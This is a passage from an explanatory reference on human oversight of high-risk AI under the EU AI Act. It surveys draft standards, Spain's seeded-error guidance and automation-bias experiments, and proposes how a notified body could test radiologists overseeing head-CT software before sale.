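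The standard on human oversight is Part 3 of the prEN 18229 series. DIN, the German standards organisation, published the draft in August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. DIN charges at least €105.20 for the text, but the table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is free. The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It has clauses on reaction time, overload, and cases where real-time intervention is technically impossible. Another clause concerns limits on the remaining risk when the provider leaves a measure to the deployer, which might restrain a company that wants to leave every measure to the hospital.

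The draft also has a clause called "Testing for automation bias", which is encouraging because Article 14 mentions only awareness. But the clause must be short, since it shares a page with the clause on awareness and the start of the next topic. That leaves little room to specify how many overseers to test, on which cases, and what result is good enough. Remote biometric identification gets about two pages, with clauses on the reviewers' competence and their independence from each other.

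The standard for robustness is further behind. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed three parts of the series, on logging, transparency and human oversight. On 4 August, DIN recorded the start of work on Parts 4 and 5, on accuracy and robustness. Neither has a draft yet. Both topics seem to have been moved out of Part 2, since DIN's entry for that part is still titled "Accuracy and robustness" but its abstract is about transparency.

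The quality management standard took about a year to go from public comment to application. At that pace, a draft standard on robustness would have to appear around the end of 2026 to be ready for Annex III systems in December 2027. Makers of medical software have eight months longer.

Portail Qualité lists a conformity assessment framework, prEN 18285, as still in development. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, expects it to set out the types of evidence needed for each of the Act's requirements. If it requires user trials as evidence of oversight, notified bodies will have much less freedom to accept a description of the override button instead.

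The other is ISO/IEC 42105, an international standard on human oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists it among the documents that should guide compliance testing. Work on the standard began in 2023 and a DIN draft edition existed by November 2025, but Portail Qualité still listed it as unfinished in July 2026. Its title indicates that it will contain guidance rather than requirements. An international standard gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act unless a European standards organisation adopts it and the Commission lists it. The same limit applies to the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks, which ISO and IEC have already published.

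### What Spain's supervisor recommends

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has written a guide to human oversight to help companies until the harmonised standards arrive (AESIA, 2025). It came from a Spanish pilot in which companies worked with authorities and technical advisers on compliance. The guide is not binding, and AESIA plans to update it for the 2026 amendments.

For high-risk systems, AESIA usually recommends that a person validate every action before it takes effect, even when there are many actions. It is wary of leaving human review until after the system has acted, because some harm is difficult to undo. It also wants a way to switch the system off immediately, and logs that record both what the system proposed and what the person finally did. With such logs, a hospital could at least count how often its radiologists disagree with the software.

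On interpretation, the guide recommends explanations that move from the general to the particular, use language suited to the reader, and show what would have had to be different to change the output. Everyone who works with the system should receive training, followed by an evaluation of what they learned.

AESIA's most useful idea is a "forced error" mode, a function the provider builds in to produce some wrong outputs on purpose. This reference calls them seeded errors. The deployer switches the function on in a test environment before the system goes into use, and again for training, and analyses how people respond. In AESIA's example, an AI system for an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice the problem, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one. AESIA would keep the function out of live use, where someone could act on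 a seeded error.

This test comes closer to measuring oversight than anything in Article 14, but AESIA assigns it to the deployer. The guide also lists 32 documents that can help a company complete its technical documentation. One is a manual describing the forced-error function, but the list doesn't include the results of using it. Eleven of the documents come from the deployer alone, and before the first sale there may be no deployer to write them. A notified body that wanted the results could ask the provider to run the same test with a group of radiologists and put their answers in the file.

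## Do people who oversee AI catch its mistakes?

Overseers catch some of an AI system's mistakes but rarely all, and they introduce a few of their own. How many they catch depends on the task, the overseers and how often the system is wrong. Researchers have run more than a hundred experiments on this, most with AI systems that are several years old and much weaker than today's. A notified body that asked the head-CT company for a trial with radiologists would have to interpret the results in light of those experiments.

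### Forty clinicians and 200 knee scans

In a Chinese laboratory experiment from 2023, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals checked MRI scans for a torn anterior cruciate ligament, a common knee injury. Each clinician read the same 200 scans twice, 14 days apart, once alone and once with an AI system's diagnosis and confidence level on the screen. The order was random.

With the AI, the clinicians' average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, but they still made 290 mistakes in 8,000 readings. In 132 of those mistakes (45.5%), the AI was wrong and the clinician had given the right diagnosis when working alone. The researchers attributed these 132 mistakes to automation bias.

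The AI was wrong in about 9% of the readings. Clinicians still reached the right diagnosis in roughly two thirds of those, so the percentage above does not mean that they accepted almost half of the AI's errors. Working alone, they got 77% of the same readings right, so the AI's wrong answers lowered their accuracy by about ten percentage points. False overrides were very rare. When the AI was right, clinicians ended up wrong less than 1% of the time.

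The 45.5% may also overstate the AI's influence. In 0.8% of all readings, clinicians changed in the opposite direction, from a wrong diagnosis without the AI to a right one despite its wrong advice. People evidently change their minds about difficult scans from one fortnight to the next, which probably explains some of the 132 mistakes.

The AI alone would have been right in about 91% of the readings, so clinicians using it did better than clinicians or the AI alone. The experiment is therefore a fairly good example of oversight that works, although it also looks like a warning about automation bias. It was a laboratory test, with no patients and only one injury to look for, and two of the researchers worked for a medical AI company.

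The researchers also interviewed twenty of the clinicians, all of whom denied that the AI had misled them. A hospital therefore can't rely on its radiologists to report whether they defer too much to the head-CT software.

### Is the AI better off without the human?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people and AI did separately and together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, which uses standard deviations so that experiments with different scales can be compared. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

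When people alone did better than the AI, combining the two did better than either, by 0.46. Adding people to an AI that was better than them made its results worse, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. They illustrate this with experiments that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI, but different tasks. The first two rows below come from those experiments and the other two from the knee scans.

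| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Knee scans, sports medicine experts | 96.5% | about 91% | 98.2% |
| Knee scans, clinicians without sports medicine training | 79.0% | about 91% | 95.5% |

The last row does not fit the pattern, since these clinicians were much less accurate than the AI and still improved on it. This may be because they could read the patient's medical history, while the AI had only the images. If so, an overseer's access to information the AI lacks may matter more than the overseer's overall skill.

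The AI in these experiments is out of date. Systems have improved greatly since June 2023, so AI alone must now beat people at more tasks, and the experiments found that adding a person made results worse on tasks of that kind. *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, predicts that the gap between what teams of people and AI could achieve and what they do achieve will widen as AI advances.

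These findings do not show that hospitals should remove the radiologist, for two reasons. First, accuracy counts every error equally, but a missed bleed matters far more to a hospital than an unnecessary second look. Second, the results varied hugely between experiments, and chance explains almost none of that variation. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular product, which is a good reason to test the product itself.

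### Rare errors

People who search images for something, such as a weapon in a suitcase or a tumour in a scan, miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. People who almost never find a target tend to stop looking sooner and to want stronger evidence before reporting one. Overseers are looking for the AI's errors, so better software can make the remaining errors harder to catch by making errors rarer.

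*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a signal detection problem, in which the overseer must tell wrong outputs from right ones using uncertain evidence. An overseer who sets a lower threshold for objecting catches more errors but also overrides more correct outputs. When errors are rare, these false overrides quickly outnumber the errors caught.

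Suppose, using invented numbers, that the head-CT software is wrong on 10 of every 1,000 scans. A suspicious radiologist catches 8 of the 10 errors but also overrides 5% of the 990 correct answers, or about 50 scans, so the hospital ends up with about 52 wrong answers instead of 10. A more trusting radiologist objects only to glaring errors, catches 4, and makes 5 false overrides. That leaves 11 wrong answers, still one more than the software alone. The second radiologist may still be worth having if the four catches were life-threatening bleeds and the five false overrides led only to repeat scans.

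The AI in the knee experiment was wrong about once in every eleven readings. If the head-CT software is wrong once in a hundred, the people overseeing it will probably catch fewer than two thirds of its mistakes.

More recent work is not encouraging. In 2025, Tobias Rieger and colleagues examined why highly reliable decision aids often lead to disappointing performance. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as evidence that overseers miss wrong outputs and introduce new errors. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which people judged answers from an AI that they knew was usually but not always right. The simple methods the researchers tried for assisting them did not help overall. In the second study, participants grew more confident in the AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

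### Unfair outputs

A radiologist can at least look for a bleed that the software missed, but a recruiter who sees a tool reject one woman cannot tell from that case whether it treats women worse than men.

In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested oversight of this kind of error on 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public do timed sums and decide how much of a loan to repay, as they report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" models ignored both. The professionals then chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these people.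 Some received advice from a fair model, some from a generic model and some received none. Their pay depended on how well a person they chose had performed. The researchers told them which kind of AI they had and that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. They somewhat favoured women when deciding without AI, but discriminated against women when using the discriminatory AI. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

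The recruiters did not follow either AI very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. But this reluctance did not protect the female applicants. An auditor who saw recruiters often override a hiring tool could easily mistake this for vigilance, when the recruiters were following their own preferences and still absorbing some of the tool's bias.

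The payment scheme complicates the result. The generic hiring model was more accurate than the fair one (91.3% against 84.5%), so participants had a financial reason to follow it. Real recruiters also have a financial reason to do so, since their employers want good hires. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which is also part of the Commission, concluded from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. This finding is awkward for the Commission because its own AI legislation relies on oversight to protect fundamental rights.

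There may be no agreed right answer to compare the overseer's decision with. Laux and Ruschemeier imagine a provider that sets minimum selection rates for minority applicants as its own test of fairness, and ask whether the employer's overseer is bound by it. They conclude that, for now, only expert testimony can prove that automation bias occurred. That seems right for hiring but too pessimistic for the head-CT software, because a later scan or operation can usually show whether there was a bleed. The knee researchers could measure how often wrong advice misled their clinicians because they also had a right answer to compare with.

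### What makes overseers better or worse

Expertise helps people resist wrong AI answers but does not make them immune. Across 200 knee scans, wrong AI answers misled each sports medicine expert 1.6 times on average, and each clinician without that training 4.5 times. TechTarget reports that in an experiment led by the radiologist Thomas Dratsch in Cologne, wrong AI suggestions affected even highly experienced radiologists, though less than junior ones. Vaccaro and colleagues, however, found no significant difference between types of participant.

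Explanations have helped less than Spain's AI supervisor seems to hope, and a plausible one can make a wrong answer more convincing. Across the pooled experiments, neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment from 2022 and 2023 in which clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed patients from nine written cases, some with help from a deliberately biased AI. According to AuntMinnieEurope's report of the same title, the biased AI reduced their accuracy to 61.7%. Explanations that could have exposed the bias raised it only to 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant difference.

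The evidence on training and warnings is mixed. Before the test, the knee researchers told clinicians how accurate the AI was, showed them examples of its mistakes and warned them about low-confidence answers. Clinicians still made errors most often in a range where the AI's stated confidence was only 25%. In *Check the box!*, a 2023 hiring experiment, people checked applications more thoroughly if they had heard about the system's errors, but not if they had only heard that they were responsible for the outcome. In another series of experiments, a general warning about AI errors made people less likely to adopt the AI's biases, but they still made more mistakes than people who had no AI. The awareness of automation bias that Article 14 calls for is therefore a weak safeguard, though it helps somewhat, especially when people also learn specifically where the software fails.

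Time pressure very likely makes oversight worse, although the experiments here did not test it directly. The editorial published with the American experiment warned that ordinary time pressure would compound automation bias, but this was an opinion, not a measurement. Among the clinicians reading knee scans, those without sports medicine training cut their reading time from 16.1 seconds a scan to 8.9 with the AI's help, while the experts took about as long as before. The less experienced clinicians may have checked less, but nobody forced them to hurry.

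In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had marked 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many participants tried to re-mark every answer themselves and found this ineffective and frustrating. Checking everything is the obvious way to catch rare errors, but it removes the time savings the employer probably bought the system for.

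The head-CT company could also design its software so that the radiologist has to decide before seeing the AI's output. This would at least ensure that the radiologist looked at the scan. Whether it catches more errors depends on what happens when the radiologist and the software disagree, and a radiologist who usually finds the software right has good reason to defer to it.

The knee researchers considered a more selective version, which would withhold the AI's answer on the 16 scans (of 200) where it was more likely to mislead than to help. They estimated that this would reduce misled readings from 132 to 77, but total mistakes by only 8.6%. They calculated these figures from the existing readings instead of running the test again. A later simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence collaborative performance*,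 suggests that withholding answers helps when people are more accurate than the AI, but that showing every answer is better when the AI is more accurate.

Finally, overseers need the authority to override the AI and must feel free to use it. In follow-up interviews and workshops, thirteen of the Joint Research Centre's participants saw themselves as representing their employer, showed no willingness to challenge company guidelines, and put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override. Gaube and colleagues add that productivity targets can reward people for accepting outputs quickly. When they worked through a hiring case with two official overseers, they noticed a risk that each overseer would leave the responsibility to the other. The AI Act's rule that two people must verify a biometric match carries the same risk.

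### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. Governments adopt algorithms they know are flawed and require a person to oversee them. The evidence suggests that people cannot do what these rules expect, so the flaws remain. The rules still make the algorithms look safe enough to use and let vendors and agencies blame the overseer when something goes wrong. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

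Other work supports much of Green's argument. Gaube and colleagues, who want to make oversight work, accept that it can create an "illusion of control" and turn overseers into scapegoats. The Joint Research Centre's results also closely fit what Green's paper describes.

Green's first premise is too strong if it means that people can never oversee AI effectively. The knee clinicians corrected most of the AI's errors and rarely overrode it when it was right, and people also did well with the birds. Green was also writing about government algorithms such as risk scores, where the correct answer may not be known for years, if ever, and not about scans that a specialist can read unaided.

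The worry that oversight legitimises bad products also applies unevenly to the AI Act. A provider cannot legally use oversight to make up for inadequate accuracy or robustness, because Article 15 sets separate requirements for both. But the Act gives no figures for accuracy, so a provider could argue that a fairly high error rate is "appropriate" because a radiologist will catch the errors. A notified body should ask the provider what share of errors radiologists catch. Nobody outside the company has to ask the maker of a hiring tool for that figure before sale, and the evidence on overseers is worse for hiring tools.

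### Conditions for effective oversight

In Faas and colleagues' summary, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions, and an overseer is effective if and only if all of them hold.

| Condition | Meaning | How it could fail with the head-CT software |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The overseer can intervene to reduce the risk | The surgeon has already acted on the software's alert |
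| Epistemic access | The overseer knows enough to recognise the risk and deal with it | Nobody has told the radiologist which bleeds the software tends to miss |
| Self-control | The overseer is in command of their own actions | The radiologist is exhausted at the end of a night shift |
| Fitting intentions | The overseer is motivated to do the job properly | The hospital rewards the radiologist only for speed |

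Gaube and colleagues build on this list and split the second condition into three parts. The relevant information must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. A warning about a blurred scan may sit in a log that the radiologist never opens, appear as an icon too small to see, or be so vague that the radiologist ignores it. Each fault needs a different repair, and the provider can make most of these repairs.

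They also spread the work over several people. In their head-CT example, the radiologist corrects individual results, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and clinical safety officers watch for a decline in the software's performance. This partly answers Green, because an organisation can do things one overseer cannot. An analyst with a thousand decisions can detect a bias against women that a recruiter couldn't see in a single application. However, the deployer is mostly responsible for these extra layers, and they may not exist when the notified body makes its assessment.

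Overseers can also lose the skill they need. Gaube and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI get less practice at the underlying task, citing a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues on this risk among doctors who perform colonoscopies. A radiologist who trained before the software arrived may oversee it better than one who has always worked with it.

The four conditions explain failures better than they predict them. The knee clinicians could override the AI freely, knew that it made mistakes, and had no obvious reason to want a wrong diagnosis. They still reached the wrong diagnosis in about a third of the readings where the AI was wrong. If we say they lacked epistemic access in those cases, then every missed error counts as a lack of access, and an assessor who checked the conditions in advance would have learned little about how many errors to expect. Someone has to count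 the errors, and Green, despite his doubts about oversight, also asks for that kind of evidence.

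## How can human oversight be tested before sale?

An assessor can use a checklist of oversight features, or run an experiment to count how many of the system's errors real overseers catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, by Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum, places these at two ends of a range. Checklists are cheap and resemble what auditors already do. Experiments show whether oversight works, but they cost more and need people who know how to run them.

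### What a checklist proves

The first three rows below are Langer, Lazar and Baum's sample items, which come almost directly from Article 14. The last two rows come from a longer list in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025).

| Checklist item | What a "yes" proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has made the overseer aware of overtrust in AI | The overseer received a warning | Whether the overseer now relies on the AI any less |
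| The overseer has had adequate training on the system's capacities and limits | A course took place | Whether the overseer recognises the scans on which the software tends to fail |
| There is a stop button | The button exists, and works if the assessor presses it | Whether the overseer would press it in time |
| An operator can take control at any time | The override function works | Whether the overseer overrides the right outputs |
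| Tamper-evident logs record what the system does | A reviewer can reconstruct events later | Whether anyone noticed the error when it happened |

Before the first sale, an assessor can check the first two items only by reading the warning and the training material.

Buscemi and colleagues sort ways of verifying compliance with the Act into controls, which are checks on procedures, documents and safeguards, and tests, which measure how something behaves. Five of their seven methods for robustness are tests, but all seven for human oversight are controls. Three of those seven concern whether users can consent to the AI, adjust it or opt out, which has little to do with catching errors. Another is a check on whether operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary, and it would become a test if someone measured their ability to do so. They do not present their list as exhaustive,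 and they drew it from standards, an auditors' manual and research literature, so the lack of oversight tests probably reflects current practice more than their own choices.

Checklists are still useful to the company itself. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with an Italian bank to turn the Act's requirements into guiding questions for the provider of a hiring tool. The questions are meant to prompt reflection and help collect evidence. They also reveal a problem the provider might otherwise overlook. If the tool runs on another company's general-purpose model, the provider may be unable to get the technical information it needs, which also makes oversight harder for the employer's staff. Punzi and colleagues leave empirical evaluation to future work.

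It is also hard to say when a checklist for oversight is complete. Langer, Lazar and Baum note that it could go on to specify the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift. They suggest using a checklist first and adding an experiment if the result is not clear enough. But a well-prepared company will usually get a clear result, because warnings, courses and buttons are easy to supply. It would be better to require an experiment whenever a provider claims that overseers will make up for its system's errors.

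Override rates alone cannot prove such a claim. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking how often overseers reject outputs, why, and how long they spend on each review. It also warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean oversight is good. An assessor needs to know which rejected outputs were wrong, and the simplest way to find out is to choose the outputs beforehand.

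### A test for the head-CT software

Testers can plant errors in an AI system's results and see whether the people overseeing it catch them, a method radiology researchers already use. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, first without AI. In the other three sessions, the radiologists saw results that supposedly came from an AI system, 12 of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong (eight false alarms and four misses).

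A notified body could ask the head-CT company for something similar with more people. Suppose the company recruits twenty radiologists from several hospitals. They should be typical of the software's future users, so the group should include trainees and people who work nights, and should not be made up of the specialists who helped design the product. Each radiologist reads 200 archived scans for which a later scan or an operation settled the diagnosis. The software is wrong on 20 of them. Because the scans are old, nobody's treatment depends on the result.

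The best seeded errors are mistakes the software really made, which the company can collect from its own robustness tests. Invented errors may be much easier or harder to spot than real ones. The set should include missed and false haemorrhages, in a different random order for each radiologist. The radiologists know that the software can be wrong, but not how often.

Tests should also use the final version of the screen, because a good result with one layout is weak evidence about another. In *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence*, people in two online experiments checked information that an AI system had extracted. Both what they learned before the task and how the information was displayed during it affected how well they detected errors.

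The company would measure four things:

- **Correct overrides:** the share of wrong outputs that the radiologists override.
- **False overrides:** the share of correct outputs that they override.
- **Time to intervene:** how long each override takes. The contents list that DIN published for the draft European standard has separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and a test could time each of them.
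- **Safe stopping:** whether the radiologists can shut the software down. At an unannounced moment, it might start giving every scan the same answer. The radiologist has to notice, stop it and get the unread scans back into the ordinary queue.

The company has to define a safe stop before the test. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), a report on a 2025 research seminar, describes this as difficult for systems that do not work in real time, such as hiring tools, which may have no obvious safe state to return to.

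The company then needs to compare the results with no oversight. This takes almost no extra work, because it only has to count the software's own errors on the same scans. Having the radiologists read the scans without the software a few weeks earlier or later would also help show whether radiologists using the software do better than in ordinary practice.

Comparing final results matters because overseers can do their job well and the results can still be poor. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader made the final decision after either an AI system or a human had read the mammogram. The second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI than one from a human. But final accuracy was lower with the AI (80.8%) than with a human first reader (85.0%), mainly because the AI raised more false alarms to begin with.

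### Catching errors without adding more

In their signal detection approach, Langer and colleagues separate an overseer's sensitivity (how well they tell wrong outputs from right ones) from their response bias (how readily they object). The standard measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer overrides, and F is the share of correct outputs they override. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.1) is −1.28.

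A d′ of zero means the overseer is guessing. For scale, *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention* reports a d′ of 0.74 for radiologists looking for nodules in images shown for only a fifth of a second, and 0.26 for a comparison group.

Suppose the head-CT software errs on 20 of every 1,000 scans, and the radiologists score H = 0.80 and F = 0.10 in the test. Their d′ is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1, which is far better than guessing. The software gives a yes-or-no answer and an override flips it, so overriding a correct answer creates an error. The radiologists catch 16 of the 20 errors and miss four. They also override 10% of the 980 correct answers, which adds 98 errors. This leaves 102 scans wrong, compared with 20 if the radiologists had done nothing.

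Oversight reduces errors only if it removes more than it adds, so here 20 × H must exceed 980 × F. If H is 80%, F must be below about 1.6%.

| Overseer | H | F | d′ | Errors left | Errors added | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Worked example | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 4 | 98 | 102 |
| Same sensitivity, much slower to object | 22% | 0.19% | 2.1 | 15.6 | 1.9 | 17.5 |
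| Break-even | 80% | 1.6% | 3.0 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| More sensitive | 80% | 0.5% | 3.4 | 4 | 4.9 | 8.9 |

The third row is the best total that radiologists with a d′ of 2.1 could reach just by becoming more reluctant to object, on the usual assumption of two normal curves with the same spread. To reach it, they would let through more than three quarters of the software's errors. Telling radiologists to be more careful about objecting can therefore achieve very little here. They have to become better at telling the software's right answers from its wrong ones, for example with the help of useful information on the screen.

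The 1.6% target is demanding but plausible. The clinicians in the Chinese knee-scan experiment caught about two thirds of the AI's errors, with a false override rate under 1%. At those rates, oversight would also slightly reduce the head-CT software's errors, although the radiologists might catch a smaller share of errors this rare.

Hiring is harder to fit into this scheme. Langer and colleagues point out that someone must choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count unfair outputs as errors. For instance, testers could lower the score of every woman in a batch of 200 applications by the same amount and see whether the recruiter reports a problem. That would measure whether recruiters notice one kind of unfairness.

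### When a missed bleed is worse than a false one

So far every error has counted the same, although a missed haemorrhage usually does far more harm than a false one.

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 scans show a bleed, and that the software misses ten of these and reports ten bleeds that do not exist. At the rates in the worked example, the radiologists leave two errors of each kind uncorrected. They also reject nine of the 90 bleeds that the software correctly reported and 89 of its 890 correct all-clears. The hospital ends up with 11 missed bleeds and 91 false ones, compared with ten of each without oversight. Both kinds of error increase, so the result is worse with oversight, however much more a missed bleed counts than a false one.

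Radiologists who are afraid of missing a bleed would probably behave differently. Suppose they still reject 10% of correct all-clears, but only 1% of correctly reported bleeds. Missed bleeds then fall from ten to about three, while false alarms still rise to 91. The hospital has 7.1 fewer missed bleeds and 81 more false alarms, which is worthwhile if a missed bleed does more than about 11 times as much harm as a false alarm. Many doctors would surely accept that trade, even though the total number of errors has more than quadrupled.

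A test report should give the false override rate separately for positive and negative answers, because a single rate of 10% could come from either oversight that saves lives or oversight that makes outcomes worse.

### How many overseers are enough?

Suppose fifteen radiologists try to stop the software safely and all of them succeed. At 95% confidence, this test rules out only failure rates above about 18%. If 18% of all radiologists would fail, a group of fifteen would still have about a 5% chance of containing no failures (0.82 to the power of 15). Ruling out failure rates above 5% takes 59 radiologists without a failure, and ruling out rates above 1% takes 299.

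Seeded errors give more data per person, since each radiologist faces many. Twenty radiologists with 20 errors each produce 400 results. However, a careful radiologist tends to be careful throughout, so results from the same person resemble one another. To account for this, statisticians divide the number of results by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of results per person and ρ is the correlation between results from the same person. With a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 2.9, and the 400 results carry about as much information as 138 independent ones. If the radiologists catch 80% of the errors, the margin of error is about ±7 percentage points, compared with ±4 for 400 independent results.

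Testing each radiologist on more errors does not help much. With 40 errors each, the same twenty radiologists provide the equivalent of 163 independent results, and they could never provide more than 200, however many errors were added. Forty radiologists with 20 errors each provide 276, so the company should spend its money on more radiologists.

False overrides are harder to measure. The twenty radiologists would see 3,600 correct answers, but at the same correlation these provide only as much information as about 190 independent ones. An observed false override rate of 1% would then be compatible with a true rate of over 2%, so the test could not show whether the rate was below the break-even point of 1.6%. Showing that might take around a hundred radiologists. The correlation could well be lower for false overrides, which would make the test much cheaper, but estimating it requires a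 first trial.

### Setting the pass mark

The law gives no figure for any of this. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report that the seminar's legal working group thought legal criteria alone cannot set a threshold for "sufficient" oversight, because any threshold needs a normative judgment. Statistics can be used to estimate how many bleeds the radiologists miss, but someone still has to decide how many misses are acceptable.

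The threshold for effective oversight can be more or less demanding. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels. At the lowest, people take over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. At the next, they detect its errors and decide whether to override them. The highest level is synergy, where people and AI together do better than either would alone.

The lowest level is not enough for the head-CT software, because a radiologist who can take over when the system crashes may still accept every wrong answer it gives while running. Synergy is a lot to require, since people and AI did not achieve it on average in the pooled experiments. A reasonable minimum is that patients do better with oversight than with the software alone. This fits the definition from the EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), which considers oversight effective if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes.

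The pass mark might have three parts. Radiologists must catch at least 70% of the haemorrhages that the software misses. Total harm at the software's real error rate must be lower with oversight than without it, counting one missed haemorrhage as equal to, say, 20 false alarms. At least 95% of radiologists must manage to stop the software safely. These numbers are only illustrations, and a panel of doctors would be better placed than the company to choose them.

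Each part should apply to the unfavourable end of the margin of error. If the margin is 7 points, an observed catch rate of 80% passes a 70% threshold but not a 75% one. The company should also report the lowest individual catch rates, because an average of 80% could include someone who caught only 40%.

The company and the notified body need to agree all of this before the trial with radiologists begins. A trial with several measures and twenty participants will nearly always produce some encouraging result. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that a company could defend any form of oversight in hindsight as the "best possible" option.

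### Would the results hold in a real hospital?

People in a test know that someone is watching, so they are probably more alert than they would be at four in the morning with a queue of patients. The test is therefore likely to overstate how many errors they catch, which makes a bad result more informative than a good one. If rested radiologists who expect mistakes miss half of them, tired ones are unlikely to do better. This reasoning does not apply to how often people wrongly override a correct output, because people who are looking for mistakes may also see ones that aren't there.

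Simulated shifts can reduce the problem. The radiologists work for eight or ten hours, with phone calls, urgent cases and a queue, rather than reading for an hour in a quiet room, and the assessor compares the last hours with the first. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, which a short session will not reveal. Even a long session cannot reproduce months of routine. Faas and colleagues worry that oversight may become monotonous and detached from the work that experts trained for, and a radiologist who stays motivated for a day may lose that motivation over a year.

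Seeded errors are also far more frequent than real ones. In the proposed test, the software is wrong on 10% of scans instead of 2%, which distorts the results in two ways. First, it makes oversight look more useful than it is. Suppose the radiologists catch 80% of errors and override 5% of correct answers. Each of them then ends the test with 13 wrong scans out of 200, against 20 for the software alone. At the real error rate, the same radiologists would leave 53 wrong scans in every 1,000, while the software alone would leave 20. The company must therefore report the catch and override rates and use them to recalculate the totals for real use.

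The other distortion is the low-prevalence effect, which recalculation cannot correct. The company could run some of the simulated shifts at the real error rate and measure how far the catch rate falls. If it does not, the notified body should treat the catch rate from the test as an upper limit.

A result from one workplace may not apply to another. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial tasks and proxy measures, and that researchers are only beginning to examine how people oversee AI in real settings. This objection is fair for much of the evidence and partly for the test proposed here.

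The test location itself may not affect performance much. *Radiologist Self-training* compared 562 readings of mammogram test sets by 335 Australian radiologists, some at workshops and some at their own clinics, and found no significant overall difference in performance. But the radiologists at the clinics also knew that they were reading a test set, so the comparison does not show how they perform on ordinary patients. It would be better to recruit radiologists from hospitals that differ in size, staffing and equipment, and to publish how much results vary between hospitals. If radiologists catch 85% of errors in one hospital and 50% in another, the average is of little use to a buyer, but the reason for the difference could be very useful. The notified body can then limit the certificate to conditions like those in the test.

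If twenty radiologists each read 200 scans at three minutes a scan, the test takes 200 hours of their time and, at €150 an hour, costs €30,000 in fees. Testing each of them on 20 errors at the real error rate would take 1,000 scans a person and cost €150,000. The company would also need somebody to design and analyse the study, and Langer, Lazar and Baum stress that this takes expertise in psychology or human-computer interaction, which small companies often lack. These sums seem modest for software that may be used on millions of scans, but a start-up with a niche hiring tool might not be able to afford them.

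Testing in stages keeps the cost down. The assessor starts with the checklist to avoid recruiting radiologists to test an override button that does not work. A trial with five radiologists then shows whether they overlook a warning or misread a number. The company fixes such faults before paying for the full trial. A product that does badly in the full trial goes no further.

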